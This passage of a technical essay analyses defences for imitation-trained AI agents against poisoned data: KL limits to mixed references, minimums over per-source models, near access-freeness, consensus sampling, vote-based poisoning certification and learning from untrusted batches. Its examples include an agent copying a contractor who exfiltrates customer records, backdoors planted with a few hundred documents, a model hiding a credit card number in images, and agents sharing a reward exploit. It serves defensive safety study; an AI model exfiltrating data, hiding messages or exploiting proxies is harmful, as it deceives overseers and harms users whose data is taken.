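KL(π‖(1 − ε)τ + εν) ≤ b.

As with any mixed reference, an agent can still copy the bad writers while keeping its KL divergence from the reference to at most ln(1/ε) nats. More data doesn't help, because it only raises the probability the imitator assigns to the crowd containing bad members. Asking for help doesn't solve the problem either, because if a random member of the crowd answers each request, bad members answer a fraction ε of them. The pessimistic imitator only deals with contamination that nobody wrote, so it preserves the bad members' contamination.

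### The minimum over separate sources

Developers can do better if they know which data came from which source. Suppose they train one model ρ_i on each of k sources, and each model reproduces its source exactly. Let m(y) be the lowest probability that any model gives to outcome y, and let the overlap Z be the sum of m(y) over all outcomes. The rescaled minimum, m(y)/Z, is a policy whose probabilities add up to 1.

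If source j is clean, its policy τ_j is one of the k models, so m(y) ≤ τ_j(y). It follows that

- if KL(π‖m) ≤ b, then KL(π‖τ_j) ≤ b;
- if KL(π‖m/Z) ≤ b, then KL(π‖τ_j) ≤ b + ln(1/Z).

This derivation is new here, but it adds little to the proof by Cohen and colleagues. Rescaling carries a penalty of 0.7 nats if the overlap is 50% and 4.6 nats if it is 1%. Without rescaling, an agent that always acts is at least ln(1/Z) from m, so an agent with a smaller budget must sometimes abstain.

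Suppose five contractors record office tasks, and one of them copies customer records to a private account in every session. This behaviour appears in 20% of the pooled sessions, and an agent with a KL budget of 1 nat can do it in up to 86% of episodes. Suppose also that the other four contractors do something similar by accident once in a million sessions, and that the five models overlap by 50%. With the rescaled minimum as its reference, the agent can copy the records in at most about 15% of episodes, so a KL budget is still a weak limit even when the reference is clean. A ratio cap of 10 on the same reference would allow the copying in at most 0.002% of episodes.

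The clean source can differ from one act to another. All five contractors could have bad habits, and the minimum would still suppress each habit as long as at least one other contractor almost never shared it. But the method fails if every source contains the same bad behaviour. If the sources are five parts of the public web and a backdoor takes 250 documents per model, an attacker who can reach all five needs 1,250 documents, only five times as many as for one model.

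Models can share a fault in other ways. If developers fine-tune all k models from one base model, anything bad in the base model can survive in every copy. The models may also be uncertain in the same way. For instance, in the silent-teacher experiment, five models trained on five clean sources might all have assigned some probability to a teacher who says nothing, and their minimum would have done so too.

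### Averages and vetoes

Keeping an agent close to several models with KL penalties averages their probabilities instead of taking the minimum. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, prove that the policy with the smallest sum of KL(π‖ρ_i) over two models is their geometric mean, rescaled. If the divergences are reversed, to KL(ρ_i‖π), it is the ordinary average. For example, if a clean model gives an act a probability of one in a million and a poisoned model gives it 50%, the ordinary average is about 25%, the geometric mean is about 0.07% before rescaling, and the minimum is one in a million.

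A developer could instead set a separate budget of b nats for each model, which would guarantee KL(π‖τ_j) ≤ b without a combined reference.

Narang and colleagues used the minimum to clean up fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each source, took the rescaled minimum of the copies' predictions at every token, and used it to write new answers to the original prompts. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on those answers. In one test, both sources taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught it to begin them with a different unwanted word. In another, the sources passed on a preference for pandas or eagles through lists of numbers, as in the owl experiment.

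The method suppressed the unwanted behaviour and kept what the sources had in common. In a more practical test, it reduced unsafe medical advice while preserving the model's ability to classify users' requests. The final model behaved much like the combined copies but needed only as much computation per token as a single model. However, it was trained to imitate the minimum, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

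Strict agreement also discards skills that only some sources teach. Narang and colleagues describe a version that requires only a quorum of the copies to agree, on the assumption that more sources teach the useful skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour. Another version counts different wordings of the same answer as agreement.

### Near access-freeness

Taking the minimum over separately trained models comes from research on copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) looks for a way to stop a model from reproducing a protected work in its training data. It calls a model near access-free if its output stays close to that of a second model trained without the work. The strictest version caps the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's for every possible output.

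Training a separate model without each protected work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues therefore split the data into two parts, with each work in only one of them, and train a model on each part. For any protected work, one of the two models was trained without it. Their combined model is the rescaled minimum of the two. It makes any output at most 1/(1 − TV) times as likely as the model trained without the work does, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models. This bound is the factor 1/Z from the derivation above, because the overlap of the two models is 1 − TV.

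In the simplest example, two models each recite a different memorised text half of the time and otherwise behave identically. The combined model never recites either text. The researchers also tested a related method on small images, after adding many copies of two pictures to the training data. The method rejected 3.5% of the images that an ordinary model produced, and none of 2,000 images from the resulting model was a copy of either picture.

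If a work can appear in up to m documents, the data must be split into m + 1 parts to guarantee that at least one part doesn't contain it. By the same reasoning, 250 poisoned documents would require 251 models. Fewer might be enough in practice, since splitting 250 documents evenly among five models gives each model only 50, and 100 were too few for the gibberish backdoor.

Copyright is an easier problem in one respect, because authors don't usually plant copies of their work in every part of a dataset. Even so, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable someone to copy a work word for word. According to the paper, the guarantee covers only one prompt, chosen independently of the training data. An agent that takes hundreds of actions has a similar problem, because the allowances for each action add up.

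### Consensus sampling

The minimum lets a single malicious or broken model block every output. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes instead that at least s of k models are safe. It addresses harm that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary picture. A model that hides a message gives its picture a much higher probability than the other models do, so comparing the models' probabilities can reveal such harm.

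The paper first considers taking the median of the k models' probabilities for each output and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If most of the models are safe, the chance of a bad output is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap. With three safe models out of five, a risk of 10⁻⁶ each and an overlap of 30%, this bound is 10⁻⁵. But nobody knows how to sample efficiently from the rescaled median, so the paper proposes the following algorithm instead.

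1. Choose one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each model gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output is rejected, start again, and abstain after R rejections.

The probability of drawing an output in step 1 is the average over all k models. Multiplying it by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s lowest values, which can't exceed the average over the s safe models. Adding up the bad outputs over R rounds shows that

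risk ≤ R · (average risk of the s safest models).

The bound holds for any set of bad outputs, so nobody has to define what is harmful. It also holds whatever the other k − s models do.

With k = 5, s = 3, R = 10 and a risk of 10⁻⁶ for each clean model, the chance of a bad output from consensus sampling is at most 10⁻⁵. This bound holds with one or two malicious members, whereas a plain mixture has a risk of 20% with one member that always misbehaves and 40% with two. With three malicious members, the assumption fails and the bound no longer applies.

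The probability of abstaining is exactly (1 − Z_s)^R, where Z_s is calculated by averaging the s lowest probabilities the models assign to each output, then summing these averages over all outputs. If most of the models are safe, Z_s is at least 1/s times the overlap of the k − s + 1 safe models that agree best. The table shows the resulting upper limits on the probability of abstaining for k = 5 and s = 3.

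| Overlap of three safe models | Abstention, R = 10 (risk at most 10⁻⁵) | Abstention, R = 100 (risk at most 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8% | practically 0 |
| 30% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 3% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 97% |

Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method has both a lower worst-case risk and less abstention. But a user who keeps retrying after the algorithm abstains effectively raises R, so the risk accumulates.

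The method should work better against backdoors than against hostile prompts. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models, whereas some hostile prompts already work on many models. The method could also fail for agents trained against the same faulty proxy. Five agents with five separate references might all learn the same exploit and agree on it, so combining the references before training an agent would be safer.

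### Testing consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on random 64-bit strings and on pictures. In the string test, one of three sources hid a secret in its strings. A one-bit secret appears in half of all random strings by chance, so there was little basis for rejecting it. The safe sources produce longer secrets less often, and the algorithm suppressed those more strongly.

The image experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as tokens. One of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture, and a decoder could recover it each time. An ordinary mixture would pick one of these pictures a third of the time. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned a picture containing the number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4.

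This was an easy case because the two safe sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly, and the malicious source put all its probability on its own picture. The formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% for this arrangement, and the results roughly match. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of bad pictures could be as high as 12%. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a check that the algorithm works as expected, not as a test against a skilled attacker.

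### Low overlap

Independently trained language models may agree far less. Two models that differ slightly in punctuation or word choice can assign very different probabilities to a page of text, because the small differences multiply. Vyas and colleagues measured the disagreement one token at a time, using pairs of models trained on two halves of a web dataset. Rescaling the minimum raised log-probabilities by an average of 0.35 nats per token for models with 125 million parameters and 0.16 nats for models with 350 million.

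Even the smaller figure adds up to about 40 nats over a 256-token episode, four times the 10-nat budget in the silent-teacher experiment. The guarantee for a clean source would then be b + 40 nats, which permits almost anything. The fall from 0.35 to 0.16 suggests that larger models may agree better. Comparing whole episodes also loses less than rescaling at each token. Kalai and colleagues note that a good model tends to continue in a text's existing style, which limits how far the differences accumulate.

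They suggest using the method where answers are short or tightly specified, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. For longer answers, several large models could give short hints to a small trusted model, which would write the text. That would make the outputs more alike but limit them to what the small model can write with those hints.

Some of the loss is unavoidable. If only one of five models can produce a brilliant solution, the others give it a low probability, and the algorithm treats it like a back door. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the model that produced the solution could be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that looked like the most elegant design when the American standards agency adopted it but turned out to contain a back door planted by the National Security Agency.

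### Answering without abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) introduces Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It works like consensus sampling for R rounds. If it rejects every output, it takes those that came closest to acceptance and returns the one whose k − s highest model probabilities have the largest sum.

The bound on risk then has an extra term:

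risk ≤ R · (average risk of the s safe models) + (1 − Z_s)^R · u,

where u is the chance that the fallback returns a bad output. The paper treats this term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows, but it shrinks very slowly if the overlap is tiny. In the example with k = 5, R = 10 and an overlap of 30%, the fallback may be needed 35% of the time. The guaranteed limit on risk therefore rises from 10⁻⁵ to about 35%, unless something else keeps u low. The models that most favour an output may also be the malicious ones.

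In simulations with a minority of unsafe models, the new method returned an answer from a safe model 83% of the time, compared with 20% for consensus sampling. But consensus sampling abstained 72% of the time, and the paper's measure seems to count abstentions as failures. If so, consensus sampling returned an answer from an unsafe model about 8% of the time, and the new method about 17%. When the unsafe models colluded, these figures rose to about 16% and 32%. An unsafe model's answer isn't always harmful, so these are not rates of harm. Still, the new method gives more useful answers partly by accepting more answers from unsafe models.

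### Counting poisoned documents

Another approach divides the training data into many parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote on every token. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses the votes to calculate how many training examples an attacker would have to change to produce a particular harmful output. It pessimistically assumes that changing one example gives the attacker full control over the vote of the model trained on it.

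If 90 of 100 models vote for one token and 10 for another, an attacker who changes 39 or fewer training examples cannot change the result. The attacker would have to change at least 45 to make a specific harmful token win if no model had voted for it. The method could certify some of an agent's tool calls against attackers who changed up to 0.5% of the training examples. In tests with real backdoors, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

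Certifying a token against 250 changed examples takes at least 501 models, all voting the same way, and running that many models takes a lot of compute. The certificate also depends on how many examples were changed, not how many sources they came from, so it offers little protection against a contractor who supplied a tenth of the data.

### Many samples from each source

Knowing the sources also helps developers estimate the trusted policy itself. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2018) studies data that arrives in batches, one from each source. A fraction ε of the sources are malicious and can supply any data, even after seeing everyone else's. Each honest source supplies n independent samples from a distribution within distance η of a common one.

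They prove that a learner can estimate the common distribution with an error proportional to

η + ε/√n.

The result requires ε to be below 1/900, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many sources. When all the honest sources follow the same distribution, η is zero, and taking a hundred times as many samples per source reduces the error by a factor of ten. With anonymous single samples, no amount of data can reliably reduce the error below the order of ε.

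Larger batches help because a bad source's whole batch has to look plausible. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is hard to tell from a fair one after one flip, but easy after 100,000. A small difference between two distributions becomes about √n times as large over a batch of n samples. The attackers can distort the distribution of batches by only ε, so they can shift the estimate by only about ε/√n.

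However, honest writers differ from one another, and η, the amount by which they can differ from the common policy, limits how accurate any method can be. If η is 0.05, no method can guarantee an error below 0.1 in the same measure. The algorithms are also impractical for language, because one takes time exponential in the number of possible outcomes and the other needs time and data exponential in the batch size.

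### Mostly untrusted data

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study learning when most of the data may be bad. If half of the data is bad, the bad half could be a shifted copy of the good half, and the learner could not tell which half was good. They therefore let the learner return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. If only 10% of the data is good, the list might contain ten or more answers.

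Developers can then use a small set of verified data to pick the right candidate from the list. If the m candidates are different enough, the number of verified samples needed grows only with the logarithm of m. Developers could check a few hundred episodes by hand and use them to interpret millions of unchecked ones.

The accuracy of the list limits the accuracy of the final choice. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues' error bound grows roughly as 1/√(1 − ε), so it is about three times as large when 10% of the data is trusted as when almost all of it is. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only low-accuracy lists, and that learners that used verified data to choose from them inherited the error.

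### Small errors and rare acts

An estimate can be accurate overall and still be a poor reference for an agent. Qiao and Valiant measure error as total variation distance, up to a constant factor, and an error of δ can mean that the estimate gives probability δ to something trusted writers never do. An agent can then do it every time with a KL divergence of ln(1/δ) nats from the estimate. The table assumes that ε is 0.1%, that all honest sources follow the same policy, and that the error is exactly ε/√n.

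| Samples from each source | Error | Divergence needed to do the act every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.9 nats |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.2 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 11.5 nats |

Each hundredfold increase in data from every source adds only 2.3 nats. The minimum over separate sources avoids this problem because it limits ratios. If a clean model gives an act zero probability, the minimum does too, however inaccurate the rest of it may be.

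Charikar and colleagues also bound KL(τ‖ρ) for some statistical models, but this bound gives no protection here, as the coin example showed.

Detecting a candidate that rarely does harm also requires a lot of verified data. Suppose two candidates on a list are identical except that one does a harmful act in one episode in a thousand and the other never does. It takes about 3,000 verified episodes without the act to favour the harmless one by 20 to 1. If the act occurs once in a million episodes, about three million are needed. A budget of 10 nats is still enough for an agent to make such a rare act common.
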